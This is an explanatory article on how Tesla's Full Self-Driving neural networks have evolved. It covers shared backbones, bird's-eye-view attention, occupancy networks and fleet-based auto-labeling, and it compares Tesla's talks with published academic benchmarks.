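# Tesla's neural networks for self-driving: what the company has presented and how outsiders have assessed it

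## What Tesla has presented, and the shared network it started from

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's most advanced driving software. It runs on a computer inside the car and uses neural networks, programs trained on examples, to turn camera video into steering, braking and acceleration. The version Tesla sells to customers, FSD (Supervised), needs an attentive driver. Tesla's robotaxis, which by June 2026 operated in Austin, Houston and Dallas, run without one. Unlike many competitors, Tesla does not use lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance, or detailed maps prepared in advance.

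The software has to process a lot of video in little time. The cars Tesla described in 2021 and 2022 have eight cameras, each of which takes 36 images a second at 1280 by 960 pixels. Together they produce about 354 million pixels a second, with a new set of eight images every 28 milliseconds. The car's computer can perform at most 144 trillion operations a second, or 4 trillion per set. Within that limit, the software has to find the lanes, traffic lights, vehicles, pedestrians and curbs and decide what the car does next. Newer cars have five-megapixel cameras, which produce about four times as many pixels.

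Tesla has published no full paper on this software, no code and no result on a public benchmark. Most of what outsiders know about its design comes from talks.

### The talks

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's vision team until 2022, and Ashok Elluswamy, who now leads its AI team, gave most of Tesla's talks on its neural networks. Several of the talks took place at CVPR and ICCV, which are academic conferences on computer vision.

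- 22 April 2019, Autonomy Day. Chief executive Elon Musk and other executives spent nearly three hours on the technology, according to Reisinger (2019), in *3 Takeaways From Tesla’s Autonomy Day Event*. Investors and journalists filled the room, as the University of Michigan's *Under the Hood* recounts.
- June 2021, CVPR. Karpathy made the case for driving on cameras alone. Tesla had begun to ship cars without radar three weeks earlier, he said in remarks quoted in CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Andrej Karpathy Gives A Keynote At CVPO 2021 Workshop*.
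- 19 August 2021, AI Day. In *Tesla AI Day 2021* (2021) Karpathy went through four years of designs, from networks that handled one image at a time to a transformer that places the views of all eight cameras on a single top-down grid. The program also included Dojo, Tesla's training computer, and the humanoid robot now called Optimus.
- 20 June 2022, CVPR. Elluswamy's *[CVPR'22 WAD] Keynote* (2022) introduced occupancy networks, which estimate for each small cube of space around the car whether anything fills it.
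- 30 September 2022, second AI Day. Tesla's engineers presented the occupancy networks again, this time as one part of a complete driving system.
- June 2023, CVPR. In Elluswamy's *[CVPR'23 WAD] Keynote* (2023) the new matter was a network that outputs lanes piece by piece, much as a language model outputs words, and another that generates future camera video. Elluswamy also described motion planning as one more task for the network.
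- October 2025, ICCV. By the time of Elluswamy's *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025), one end-to-end network took in pixels and put out the next driving action. Lanes and vehicles had become auxiliary outputs.
- 3 June 2026, CVPR, by the date that Tesla (2026) gives. Elluswamy's *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026) kept the same design and covered much of the same ground, with newer examples from robotaxis and from customers in Europe and China.

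### What a company talk can establish

These were recruiting events as well as technical ones. Musk opened AI Day 2021 by inviting engineers to join, and Tesla brought recruiters to its CVPR booth in 2026. A speaker who hopes to hire vision researchers has a reason to impress them, but also a reason to describe a design that they will recognize as sound. Details also recur across the talks. For example, Karpathy named two network components in August 2021, and Elluswamy named the same two ten months later. The talks are therefore decent evidence of what Tesla's engineers built and why.

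The talks are much weaker evidence of how well the system works. Tesla selected the video clips. The talks don't give error rates on a public dataset, which an academic group would normally report so that others could run their own networks on the same images and compare. Tesla also hasn't released a trained network for anyone to test. Most of the numbers in the talks measure scale: about 100,000 cars with the FSD beta in 2022, 400,000 in 2023 and 1.3 million with the current software in 2026.

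When speakers did compare accuracy, Tesla did not release the data. Karpathy reported in 2021 that cameras alone had better precision (the share of detections that are real) and recall (the share of real objects that the system detects) than the older mix of cameras and radar. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* (2021), a newsletter summary, repeats the claim, but nobody outside Tesla can rerun the comparison. In the 2023 keynote, Elluswamy acknowledged that people without a Tesla could "just take my word or look at some videos". In the 2026 talk he asked "what is the proof?" and answered with a set of extra outputs and simulations that Tesla's own engineers can use to examine the network.

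An older Tesla video shows how much a clip can leave out. In October 2016 the company released footage of a Model X driving through streets and parking, with a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Musk promoted it with the words "Tesla drives itself". Elluswamy gave a different account under oath in July 2022, in a lawsuit over a fatal 2018 crash. According to Reuters' January 2023 article *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, the car followed a predetermined route from Menlo Park to Palo Alto using 3D mapping, and drivers took over during test runs. When the team tried to show the car parking with nobody at the wheel, a test car hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot.

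Elluswamy testified that the video did not show what a production car could do at the time. He said its purpose "was to portray what was possible to build into the system" (also quoted in Fortune, 2023). The video was advertising and predates every talk in the list above, and the reported testimony does not concern later clips. But viewers could not tell from the footage about the mapped route, the interventions or the fence, and the same would be true of any selected clip of a successful drive.

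### Backbone, features and heads

A digital image is a grid of numbers, and a neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps that transform them. The steps contain adjustable values called weights. During training, a program compares the network's output with the correct answer for an example, computes a loss (a number that grows with the error), and shifts each weight slightly to lower the loss. It repeats this over a very large number of examples.

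Networks for vision commonly have two parts, a backbone and a head. The backbone turns the raw image into features, which are lists of numbers describing what is where, such as an edge at one spot or something round and red at another. The network learns these features during training, without engineers defining them. The head is a small network that uses the backbone's features for one task, such as finding traffic lights.

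At *Tesla AI Day 2021*, Karpathy began by describing Tesla's system from about four years earlier, when the car mostly kept its lane on the highway and its distance from the vehicle ahead. The software then analyzed each camera image separately. Images entered the network at 1280 by 960 pixels with 12 bits per value, which allows 4,096 levels of brightness, compared with 256 in an ordinary photograph.

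The backbone was a RegNet, a type of residual network. In a residual network, each block in a series computes a correction and adds it to its input, which makes a long series easier to train. RegNets come in a regular range of sizes, and Karpathy said Tesla chose them because they make it easy to trade accuracy against delay.

The backbone outputs features at several scales. Tesla has not given the exact sizes, but a typical network of this kind shrinks the image by factors of 8, 16 and 32, which would turn 1280 by 960 pixels into grids of 160 by 120, 80 by 60 and 40 by 30 cells. The finest grid preserves detail and has few numbers per cell. Each cell in the coarsest grid has many numbers and draws on a large part of the image, so it captures the scene's context.

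A bidirectional feature pyramid network (BiFPN) then combines the scales. It enlarges the coarse grids and merges them into the finer ones, and it also passes information from the finer grids to the coarser ones. Karpathy gave the example of a small patch of pixels that might be a distant car. If the coarse features place the patch at the vanishing point of a highway, it is much more likely to be a car.

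The heads came last in the network. The vehicle head resembled YOLO, a family of detectors that find objects in a single pass. It laid a grid over the image and indicated whether each position contained a car. If so, it also gave the car's position, width, height and type.

### Why Tesla shared the backbone

The software had to find more than cars, and Tesla soon wanted heads for traffic lights, lanes, curbs, stop signs, trash cans and cones. It attached all of them to one backbone and called the result a HydraNet, after the many-headed monster.

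The first reason for sharing a backbone was to reduce computation. In an illustrative case, with numbers that are not Tesla's, one run of the backbone takes 90 units of computation and one run of a head takes 10. Ten separate networks then take 10 × (90 + 10) = 1,000 units per image, while ten heads on a shared backbone take 90 + 10 × 10 = 190. If those 190 units just fit into the 28 milliseconds between images, the separate networks would need about 146 milliseconds, and the car could process only about seven images a second.

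The advantage grows with the number of tasks, because each new one adds 10 units in the shared design and 100 in the other. At 50 tasks the totals are 590 and 5,000. That is a realistic count, to judge by EatElephant (2021), in *Tesla Autopilot Technology Architecture Interpretation*, which lists more than 50 main tasks. (This is a machine-translated digest of Karpathy's earlier talks, and its pseudonymous writer warns that it may contain errors.)

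Sharing also reduced the computation needed for training. Tesla's engineers could run the backbone once over the training images and store, or cache, the features on disk. To improve one head, they started from the stored features and left the backbone unchanged. In the illustrative units, each pass over an image then takes 10 instead of 100. Karpathy described a cycle in which the team occasionally trains the whole network jointly, caches the features, tunes only the heads for some time, and then repeats the process. Each joint round changes the backbone, so the old cache becomes useless and the heads have to adapt to new features.

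The joint rounds took a lot of computation. EatElephant says the full set has 48 networks with about 1,000 outputs, and that training all of them once takes 70,000 hours on one graphics processor, or about a year on a machine with eight.

### Whether the tasks are independent

Karpathy also claimed that the shared layout "decouples all of the tasks", so an engineer could change one head's data or design without affecting the others, and Tesla would not have to retest them.

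While the backbone stays fixed, retraining the traffic-light head cannot change the output of the lane head, which uses only the backbone's weights and its own. The car as a whole may still need new tests, because the planning software uses all the outputs together. A fixed backbone also limits what a head can learn. If the backbone's features leave out a detail that a new task needs, tuning the head cannot recover it.

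Joint training is another matter. The program then minimizes one combined loss, a weighted sum of the losses of all tasks:

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

Training adjusts each backbone weight according to the sum of the slopes of these losses, which can have opposite signs. To use illustrative numbers again, suppose that raising a certain backbone weight by one unit would lower the traffic-light loss by 3 and raise the lane loss by 1. With equal task weights, the combined slope is −3 + 1 = −2. A training step of 0.1 times the slope raises the backbone weight by 0.2, so the traffic-light loss falls by 0.6 and the lane loss rises by 0.2. If the lane team then multiplies its task weight by four, the combined slope becomes −3 + 4 = +1. The backbone weight now falls by 0.1, so the lane loss falls by 0.1 and the traffic-light loss rises by 0.3, even though neither team has changed the other's head.

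Researchers call this interference, or negative transfer, and it is a common reason why a network with many tasks does worse at some of them than separate networks would. *When Multi-Task Learning Works* (2020), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, traces the outcome to the capacity of the shared part, how the tasks' data relate to each other, and the training procedure. If the shared part is too large, it can memorize each task separately, which removes both the interference and the benefit of learning together. A car's computer limits the size of the backbone, so Tesla's network is in the range where tasks can both interfere with and help each other.

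Tesla has not published how much accuracy its tasks gain or lose by sharing a network, but the working rules in EatElephant's digest suggest that the team found tasks competing with each other in practice. Engineers were not to raise the weight or sampling rate of their own task at will, because doing so used limited capacity that other tasks needed. Moving objects and traffic lights were to share few of the early layers, while lane lines and drivable area were to share more. Every update had to pass a set of test cases, such as unusual stop signs, before it could go in. The digest also reports that training part of the network on five tasks gave better features even when the car used only three of them.

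Karpathy's claim therefore fits the weeks between joint rounds, and the team seems to have worked this way. In 2021, according to Dynamically Typed, engineers improved different heads in parallel and then came together to retrain the backbone. The difficulty persisted in later designs. In his 2026 talk, Elluswamy described a "whack-a-mole problem", in which a fix for one situation breaks another. His remedy was to train on all the data at once in a network with enough capacity for it.

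A different weakness led Tesla to abandon the single-image HydraNet. Around 2019 Tesla worked on Smart Summon, a feature that brings the car across a parking lot to its owner. The heads marked the curbs well in each camera image, but the car needed to know where those curbs lay on the ground, and small errors in estimated distance ruined the conversion from image to ground position.

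## From camera images to a three-dimensional scene

Smart Summon ran into trouble because small errors in the image can become large errors in distance. For a camera 1.4 meters above flat ground with a focal length of 1,000 pixels (illustrative values), a curb d meters away appears 1,400/d pixels below the horizon, which is 140 pixels at 10 meters but only 28 at 50 meters. If the network marks the curb one pixel too high, the computed distance grows by 7 centimeters at 10 meters and by almost 2 meters at 50 meters. If the car brakes and its nose dips by one degree, the image shifts by about 17 pixels, and the software places the 50-meter curb 133 meters away.

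Tesla first tried a hand-written C++ program, the Occupancy Tracker, which stitched curb detections together across cameras and over time. Karpathy said at AI Day 2021 that its settings were extremely complicated to tune. Tuning also could not fix two other problems. A curb hidden behind a parked car has no pixels to project onto the ground. A nearby vehicle can span five of the eight cameras, so the software has to merge five partial views into one position and size.

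Tesla therefore moved the conversion into the network. The new network took in all eight camera images at once and produced what Tesla calls the vector space, a three-dimensional description of the road and everything on it in the car's coordinates. This description includes the positions of lines, curbs, signs and traffic lights, and the position, orientation and speed of other vehicles.

### The bird's-eye-view transformer

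The first step corrects for small differences in where the cameras point from car to car. The software warps each image into the one that a common virtual camera would have taken. Karpathy showed the average of many images from the rear-facing side cameras of different cars. The average was blurry without the correction, but with it the car's mirror was sharp. He said the virtual camera worked much better than giving the network each car's calibration numbers as an extra input.

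The backbone then extracts features from each image, as in the HydraNet. The network has to transfer these features to a bird's-eye view, a top-down grid around the car. The camera's position roughly shows which pixels belong to which grid cell, but the exact match depends on the slope of the road, and another vehicle may block the view. Tesla therefore used a transformer, which learns from examples which parts of the images to use for each cell.

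A transformer's central operation is attention. Each grid cell starts with a code for its position, made of sines and cosines, and a small network turns the code into a query, a list of d numbers. Each location in the image features supplies a key, which the network compares with the queries, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the output is

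softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The product QKᵀ contains one score for each pairing of a grid cell with an image location. The softmax function turns each cell's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the cell receives the weighted average of the values.

For example, a cell with d = 4 might get scores of 6, 2 and 0 from the keys at three image locations. Dividing by √4 gives 3, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the values at those locations include 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 as evidence for a curb, the cell receives their weighted sum, about 0.79. If a van then blocks the first location, the features and key there change, so the score can drop and the cell can draw more on the other two locations, whereas a fixed projection would keep using the van's pixels.

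Karpathy called this multi-headed self-attention. "Multi-headed" means that several such operations run in parallel. Researchers would call it cross-attention, because the queries come from the grid while the keys and values come from the images. In self-attention, all three come from the same source.

Comparing every cell with every image location takes a lot of computation. In *Tri-Perspective View for Vision-Based 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) count about 10,000 queries and 100,000 pixels per feature map in their own network, or a billion pairs for each map, and consider that infeasible. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) had already reduced the computation in *BEVFormer*, published seven months after AI Day 2021. Their network has a grid of 200 by 200 cells, each about half a meter wide. It projects four points at different heights above each cell into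 the images and uses only the features near those points for that cell.

Li and colleagues compared several ways to fill the grid on nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 recorded drives. They used the nuScenes detection score, which combines the share of objects found with errors in position, size, direction and speed. Local attention scored 44.8. Full attention scored 40.4 and used almost twice the memory, even with a coarser grid and simpler features chosen to save memory. *Lift, Splat, Shoot*, a 2020 method by Philion and Fidler, scored 39.7 with the same detection head. It spreads each pixel's features over several possible distances and adds up the features that land in the same cell. The comparison supports Tesla's choice of attention, but it also suggests that rough camera geometry helps determine where a cell's information should come from.

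### Memory over time

A single set of images does not show how fast another vehicle is moving, or that a cyclist has just disappeared behind a truck. Tesla therefore stored features from earlier images in a queue, along with the car's own speed and acceleration. The network added an entry about every 27 milliseconds so that it could still locate a vehicle that was briefly out of view.

A queue based on time can lose useful information while the car waits at a red light. If the queue holds 100 entries, it covers 2.7 seconds, so after a minute it no longer contains the lane arrows the car passed as it approached the light. Tesla added a second queue that stores an entry each time the car has traveled a fixed distance. With one entry per meter (again an illustrative number), 100 entries cover the last 100 meters of road however long the car waits.

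The stored features then went into a video module. The team tried three-dimensional convolutions, transformers and several recurrent networks, which carry a state from one moment to the next. Karpathy particularly liked the spatial recurrent network, whose state is a map. As the car moves, the network updates only the map cells that are nearby and visible. It can leave a cell unchanged while a truck blocks the view and fill it in once the truck has gone. In the trained network, different layers of the map tracked the road's edges, center and lane lines.

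In Tesla's clips, the video network kept track of hidden cars, and its speed estimates nearly matched those from radar. Li and colleagues found similar benefits in published tests of BEVFormer with and without the previous moment's grid. Using that grid cut the average speed error from 0.84 to 0.38 meters per second, and the network found over 6 percentage points more of the objects that were at least 60% hidden.

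### Occupancy networks

By 2022 the software could place known kinds of objects in the vector space, but streets also contain objects that fit no predefined category. In the *[CVPR'22 WAD] Keynote*, Elluswamy described two common ways to handle such objects and explained why Tesla had abandoned both.

One approach is to label every pixel as drivable or not. The car still has to convert the result to three dimensions, where a few pixels near the horizon determine whether a large stretch of road counts as drivable. The labels also don't include height, so the planner cannot tell an overhanging branch from a wall.

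The other approach is to estimate a distance for every pixel. The resulting depth maps look good as pictures, but when the software turns them into points in space, straight walls appear wavy and curved, and the errors grow with distance. At the edge of a vehicle, the estimated distance changes gradually from the vehicle's to the background's, which creates surfaces that do not exist. Each camera also produces its own map, and the maps do not fit together well.

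Occupancy networks skip the conversion and give each voxel, or small cube of space, a probability of being filled. A common research grid, from *Occ3D* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), covers 80 × 80 × 6.4 meters with voxels 0.4 meters on a side, for a total of 200 × 200 × 16 = 640,000 voxels. Halving the voxels' edge length would give eight times as many.

Tesla's network uses the same kind of attention as the bird's-eye view, except that each query stands for a position in three dimensions. Elluswamy compared it to the network in *Occupancy Networks*, a 2019 paper by Mescheder and colleagues. That network takes a point in space and outputs the probability that the point lies inside an object. Using attention for every small voxel would take too much computation, so Tesla's network computes features on a coarse grid and then increases the grid's resolution with learned upsampling layers.

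Elluswamy said in the *[CVPR'23 WAD] Keynote* that smaller voxels take more memory and computing time, and that Tesla can set the size differently for cars and robots. The academic review *Grid-Centric Traffic Scenario Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that the version Tesla showed at its second AI Day could also return an answer for any exact point.

### The truck that looked like a fence

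Tesla at first used occupancy only for fixed things such as walls and trees, and used a separate object network for vehicles and pedestrians. Elluswamy said that during internal testing, a car encountered a pickup truck that looked like a fence. On the highway, the object network classified it as a truck. After the truck had stood at a traffic light for several minutes, the network no longer classified it as a moving object. Neither network then covered the truck, and the car could in principle have driven into it.

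Similarly, a mannequin can look like a pedestrian, and someone crouching by the road can look like a pile of trash. Tesla therefore designed the occupancy network to cover everything that fills space, whether or not it can move, so that the car could avoid an object without identifying it. Voxels also capture shapes that a box misses, such as a load sticking out from a truck.

Once the grid includes traffic, the network must also predict motion, which Tesla calls occupancy flow. Suppose a car follows another on the highway at a distance of 30 meters, both traveling at 25 meters per second. A planner that treated the voxels filled by the lead car as stationary would predict a crash in 1.2 seconds and brake hard. If the network gives those voxels a speed of 25 meters per second, the planner can calculate that the space will be free by then. To estimate the flow, the network aligns features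 from several past moments in one coordinate frame.

The car can also use the grid to work out which areas its cameras cannot see. At a junction, it can tell that a tree blocks its view of the crossing road and how far it has to creep forward to see past it.

Elluswamy acknowledged in 2023 that some things do not fit the scheme. Smoke fills space, but a car can drive through it. Paper blowing across the road also fills voxels, and the grid doesn't record what material is in them.

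### Speed and training by rendering

Elluswamy said that the occupancy network runs within 10 milliseconds on the car's computer, faster than the cameras deliver images. The 2023 review repeats this number, but nobody outside Tesla has published a measurement. The computer can perform at most 1.4 trillion operations in that time, and the version of BEVFormer without memory needs about 1.3 trillion for one set of images. In practice, BEVFormer takes around half a second on a data-center graphics processor, including 391 milliseconds for the backbone. Tesla's number is therefore possible, but probably only if its network needs much less computation than BEVFormer or the number excludes the shared backbone.

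Tesla trains the network partly on labels that state which voxels are filled. It also uses an idea from neural radiance fields (NeRFs), networks that reconstruct a scene from photographs. The software renders an image from the predicted voxels and compares it with a real camera image that the network did not receive. For a pixel whose line of sight passes through voxels 1, 2, 3 and so on, with opacities α and colors c, the standard formula is

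C = α₁c₁ + (1 − α₁)α₂c₂ + (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)α₃c₃ + …

With opacities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5, the three voxels contribute 10%, 72% and 9% of the pixel's color. If the pixel in the real photograph has a different color, training adjusts the opacities, and so uses an ordinary photograph to correct errors in the three-dimensional scene. Because sun glare, dirt and raindrops distort colors, Elluswamy suggested also comparing more abstract image features that change less with the light.

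Academic groups have since trained occupancy networks in related ways. *GSRender* (2024) describes RenderOcc, which learns from two-dimensional labels through a NeRF-like renderer, and two others that generate such labels without human help.

### Lanes as a sequence

Grids work better for obstacles than for lanes. Karpathy complained in 2021 that turning a dense grid into usable lane lines took the car too long. Tesla's 2022 lane network avoids that step by outputting the lanes as a sequence of tokens, which include the points where lanes fork and merge. It also takes the navigation route as an input. In the 2023 keynote, Elluswamy explained why the network doesn't predict all lanes at once. If a road with faded markings has a 60% chance of having one lane and a 40% chance of having two, a network that outputs the average predicts 1.4 lanes, which is never right. A network that works token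 by token picks one of the two options and can make the later tokens consistent with it. However, it has to produce the tokens one after another, and the car needs the result within tens of milliseconds.

### Tesla's influence on published research

Moravec and Elfes built occupancy grids from sonar measurements in 1985, long before Tesla's version. Tian and colleagues point out that the classical method needs a sensor that measures distance and assumes that nothing in the scene moves. Predicting such a grid from cameras in moving traffic became a busy research field only in the last few years, and many of its papers trace that growth to Tesla. *GSRender* dates the surge of interest to AI Day 2022, and the 2023 review calls Tesla a pioneer. *Occupancy Learning with Spatiotemporal Memory* (2025) and *Dr.Occ* (2026) both list a Tesla AI Day as their first reference.

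The best-known counterparts acknowledge Tesla less consistently. The main text of *BEVFormer* does not mention the company, and neither *Occ3D* nor *OpenOccupancy*, another benchmark from 2023, cites it. The main text of the paper by Huang and colleagues doesn't mention Tesla either, but the web page for their code, *TPVFormer* (2023), is titled "An academic alternative to Tesla's Occupancy Network". Their network stores features on three flat planes (top, side and front) instead of in every voxel. A grid of 200 by 200 by 16 then needs 46,400 cells instead of 640,000.

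### How well the public versions work

Occupancy benchmarks score each type of object by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of voxels the network labeled correctly divided by the number that either the network or the true labels assign to that type. If a car fills 100 voxels and the network labels 100 voxels as car, 60 of them correctly, the IoU is 60/(60 + 40 + 40), or 43%. The mIoU is the mean over all types.

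On the nuScenes version of *Occ3D*, Tian and colleagues measured an mIoU of 26.9% for BEVFormer, 27.8% for TPVFormer and 28.5% for their own network. The test is strict, which makes these numbers sound worse than they are. It scores only voxels that the cameras can see, so a wall placed one voxel (40 centimeters) too far away counts as a complete miss.

The results by object type are more relevant to the fence-like truck. The researchers' own network scored 53% for drivable surface, 42% for cars and 23% for pedestrians, but only 8% for objects that fit no other category, which occupancy networks were mainly meant to handle. The 8% understates how often the network detected that something was there, because it also loses points for labeling a filled voxel as the wrong type, an error that would not matter for avoiding a collision. Still, the benchmark offers no evidence that camera networks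 handle strange objects well.

Scores have risen since, and by 2025 a camera network designed for speed had reached 39.4% on the same benchmark while processing 20 sets of images a second. Researchers have also looked for alternatives to dense grids, which consist mostly of empty space. *GaussianFlowOcc* (Boeder, 2025) replaces the voxels with a smaller number of soft blobs, each with its own motion.

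Predicting future occupancy remains much harder. Feng, Wang and Yang raised the average score for that task from 8.7% to 10.1% in *Gaussian-based World Model*, using lidar as well as cameras.

There is also some evidence that occupancy helps with driving decisions. *Scene as Occupancy* (2023) reports that using occupancy reduced a motion planner's collision rate by 15% to 58% on data from nuScenes. The data came from recorded drives, so other road users could not react to the planner's choices.

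### Cameras against lidar

Li and colleagues also tested object detection with lidar on the same data. Huang and colleagues did the same for point labeling, as did Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) for occupancy in *OpenOccupancy*.

| Test (higher is better) | Cameras | Lidar | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, detection score | 56.9 | 56.9 to 65.5 | 58.1 |
| Waymo vehicles, loose overlap | 28.0 | 86.6 | – |
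| Waymo vehicles, strict overlap | 6.1 | 63.8 | – |
| nuScenes, labeling lidar points (mIoU) | 69.4 | 56.3 to 81.4 | – |
| OpenOccupancy, filled or empty (IoU) | 20.1 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| OpenOccupancy, by object type (mIoU) | 12.8 | 15.8 | 20.1 |

The gap between cameras and lidar is small when the task is mainly to recognize things and large when it is to locate them. The Waymo test counts a vehicle as found only if the predicted box overlaps enough with the true one. BEVFormer's boxes were off by 68 centimeters on average, enough to fail the strict version of the test most of the time, while the lidar network's were off by 14. Cameras look best in the point-labeling test, which requires the least locating. The benchmark supplies the positions of the lidar points, and the camera network only has to label what is there.

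On *OpenOccupancy*, cameras beat lidar for motorcycles (11.2% against 5.4%) and bicycles (8.1% against 5.2%), while lidar was far ahead for buildings and other man-made structures (19.2% against 4.8%). Combining the two sensors gave the best results by object type. All these results date from 2022 and 2023, and camera networks have improved since, but they don't support the idea that lidar adds nothing.

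Scores from different benchmarks are not comparable. TPVFormer scored 27.8% on *Occ3D* and 7.8% on *OpenOccupancy*, which uses the same drives but covers a larger area with voxels half as wide.

Independent groups have built the main parts of Tesla's design and shown that they work: attention from images to a grid, memory over time, and voxels predicted from cameras alone. Their results don't show how well Tesla's own version works, because it was developed under different conditions. Tesla can draw on vastly more video than the nuScenes drives, which add up to less than six hours. But the public networks learned from labels made with lidar, which Tesla's customer cars do not have, and most of them did not have to run on a car's computer. Outsiders cannot measure the accuracy of Tesla's version because they would need to run its network, which they don't have, on recordings with independently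 measured distances.

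## How customers' cars supply the training data

Tesla's customers' cars have no lidar, so the company has to work out the correct labels for training in other ways, mainly from the video itself. Karpathy said at AI Day 2021 that networks with hundreds of millions of weights need millions of clean, varied examples in the vector space. Much of the video comes from the fleet, the customers' cars from which Tesla can collect recordings.

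A trigger is a condition that makes a car save and upload a recording, such as two cameras giving different positions for the same vehicle. In shadow mode, a new network runs in a customer's car without steering or braking, so that engineers can compare its output with what happened. In auto-labeling, large networks on Tesla's servers later turn a recording into training data by adding the positions and speeds of the objects in it.

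The data engine is the loop that connects these steps. According to Dynamically Typed, engineers run a network in shadow mode, look at its predictions and adjust the triggers. They turn wrong predictions into tests for later versions, add similar examples to the training set, retrain the network and start again.

### What leaves the car

Streaming all the video from every Tesla to the company would be impractical because there is too much of it. In June 2021 Tesla's training set of one million ten-second clips took up 1.5 petabytes, or 1.5 gigabytes per clip. At that rate, an hour of driving produces 540 gigabytes. If a million cars each drove for an hour a day, they would send 540 petabytes daily, 360 times the whole training set. Even if the video were compressed to a hundredth of that size, the cars would send more than three times the training set each day.

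Tesla trains its networks in data centers, where it had almost 10,000 graphics processors by August 2021. A network's weights stay the same until Tesla installs a new version, so the cars don't learn individually. A driver's correction at a difficult junction improves the software only if it sets off a trigger and Tesla adds the recording to the training set and trains a later network on it.

The pseudonymous researcher greentheonly, who has examined the cars' computers, similarly reports that Tesla sends cars lists of conditions and that a car uploads short snapshots when it meets one. In 2023 a group at TU Berlin recovered a deleted video with GPS coordinates from one of these computers, so footage can remain in a car after someone has deleted it. Neither has measured how much the whole fleet uploads.

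### Training a network to replace radar

Tesla has described in detail one run of the data engine, which it used to replace radar. Radar measures an object's distance and speed by bouncing radio waves off it. In May 2021 Tesla announced that it would stop fitting radar to Model 3 and Model Y cars built in the US, so the network had to estimate distance and speed from video.

According to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021), the team spent four months developing more than 200 triggers. Dynamically Typed gives the number as 221. Some triggers detected disagreement between cameras, or between the cameras and the radar. Others detected situations that engineers expected to be hard, such as entering a tunnel or following a car with objects on its roof. When someone in the audience asked whether software could invent the triggers, Karpathy said that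 general triggers would not capture the ways the network fails, and that a person has to realize that tunnels are a problem.

The network went through seven rounds of shadow mode, in which Tesla compared its output with the older network's, with the radar and with the driver's behavior. This works well for speed and distance, because the accuracy of those estimates doesn't depend on who is driving. It works less well for driving decisions, because when the new network would have braked and the driver did not, nobody can observe how traffic would have reacted to the braking.

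At AI Day 2021, Elluswamy showed a failure in which a truck dumped snow in front of a Tesla and an early version of the network lost track of the vehicle ahead. He blamed a lack of training data for such conditions. Tesla requested similar clips from its fleet and received many videos of things falling off vehicles. The auto-labeling software labeled 10,000 of them within a week, a job he said would have taken people several months. In the clip he showed, the retrained network kept track of the hidden vehicle. The team repeated the process for about 200 conditions, but Tesla has not published how often the final network still failed in each.

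The totals differ between the talks because they cover different sets of data. In June 2021 Karpathy reported one million clips and six billion labels in the training set for the first release without radar. Two months later Milan Kovac, another Tesla engineer, reported that Tesla had generated 2.5 million clips and more than ten billion labels for the project in total. The 200 conditions are probably the 221 triggers, rounded.

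The six billion labels also probably count the same car again at each moment it appears in a clip, so they cover fewer than six billion different objects. At 36 images a second, a ten-second clip covers 360 moments, and the 6,000 labels per clip come to about 17 per moment.

### From a clip to a set of labels

Tesla first bought labels from another company, but Karpathy said they arrived slowly and the quality was not great. It then built its own staff of more than 1,000 labelers, who drew outlines on single images. Later they marked each object once in three dimensions, and software projected the result into all the camera images, but even this was too slow for millions of clips. Karpathy thought people were better at recognizing what things are, and computers at geometry and tracking.

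Auto-labeling starts with a clip containing video, GPS positions and measurements of the car's motion. Elluswamy said a clip can be 45 seconds to a minute long. Large networks on Tesla's servers mark the pixels that belong to each kind of object, estimate depth and match points between images. These networks can be much slower than the one in the car because they don't have to run in real time.

The software then reconstructs the road. It represents the surface as a small network f that takes a position on the ground and returns the height there, along with a description s, such as curb or lane line:

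f(x, y) = (z, s)

The software queries the function f at millions of positions and projects the resulting points into all the camera images. If f labels a point as a curb but the image shows plain road there, this counts as an error. The software adjusts f to minimize the total error across all cameras and all moments in the clip.

Images taken as the car moves resolve distances and heights that are ambiguous in a single image. For the camera in the earlier Smart Summon example, a curb 60 pixels below the horizon could be at road level 23.3 meters away, or 20 centimeters higher and 20 meters away. After the car has driven ten meters, the curb would appear 105 pixels below the horizon in the first case and 120 in the second, so the new image shows which is correct.

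One car sees only a strip of road around its route. Tesla therefore combined clips from different trips through the same place, 16 of them in Elluswamy's example, and aligned them by their road edges and lane lines. The software then optimized all the trips together, which also produced labels for places a particular car had not driven. Elluswamy said this was not a way of building detailed maps. Once Tesla has labeled the clips, it does not need to keep the reconstruction up to date.

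For moving objects, the main advantage is that software on a server can also use later images, while a network in the car has to estimate speed from past images alone. Suppose a braking vehicle is at 0, 10 and 18 meters at three moments one second apart. The first two positions suggest a speed of 10 meters per second at the second moment, but all three together give 9, which is correct if the vehicle brakes evenly. The software can also fill in gaps. If a pedestrian disappears behind a parked car and comes out on the other side, it can join the two tracks.

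These labels are still estimates, and a network trained on them can learn their errors. In the radar project, people corrected some of the results, and Tesla could check the labels against radar data, which cars built without radar cannot supply.

Tesla has since automated more of the work. At the second AI Day in 2022, its engineers said that labeling 10,000 trips took 12 hours on a computing cluster, compared with five million hours by hand. That would be 500 hours of manual work per trip, so the comparison probably overstates the time saved. In the *[CVPR'23 WAD] Keynote*, Elluswamy described combining ordinary 3D reconstruction with neural radiance fields, which on their own can produce good-looking images from fuzzy geometry. Other offline networks turned the reconstructed lanes into connected lines and labeled traffic lights without human input.

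### Simulated scenes

Some scenes are too rare to collect even from a large fleet. Elluswamy's example at AI Day 2021 was a couple running along a highway with their dog. Others are hard to label, such as hundreds of pedestrians crossing a road, where the software can confuse one person's track with another's. Tesla builds both kinds of scene in a simulator. The simulator starts from a complete description of the scene, so the labels are exact and take almost no work to produce.

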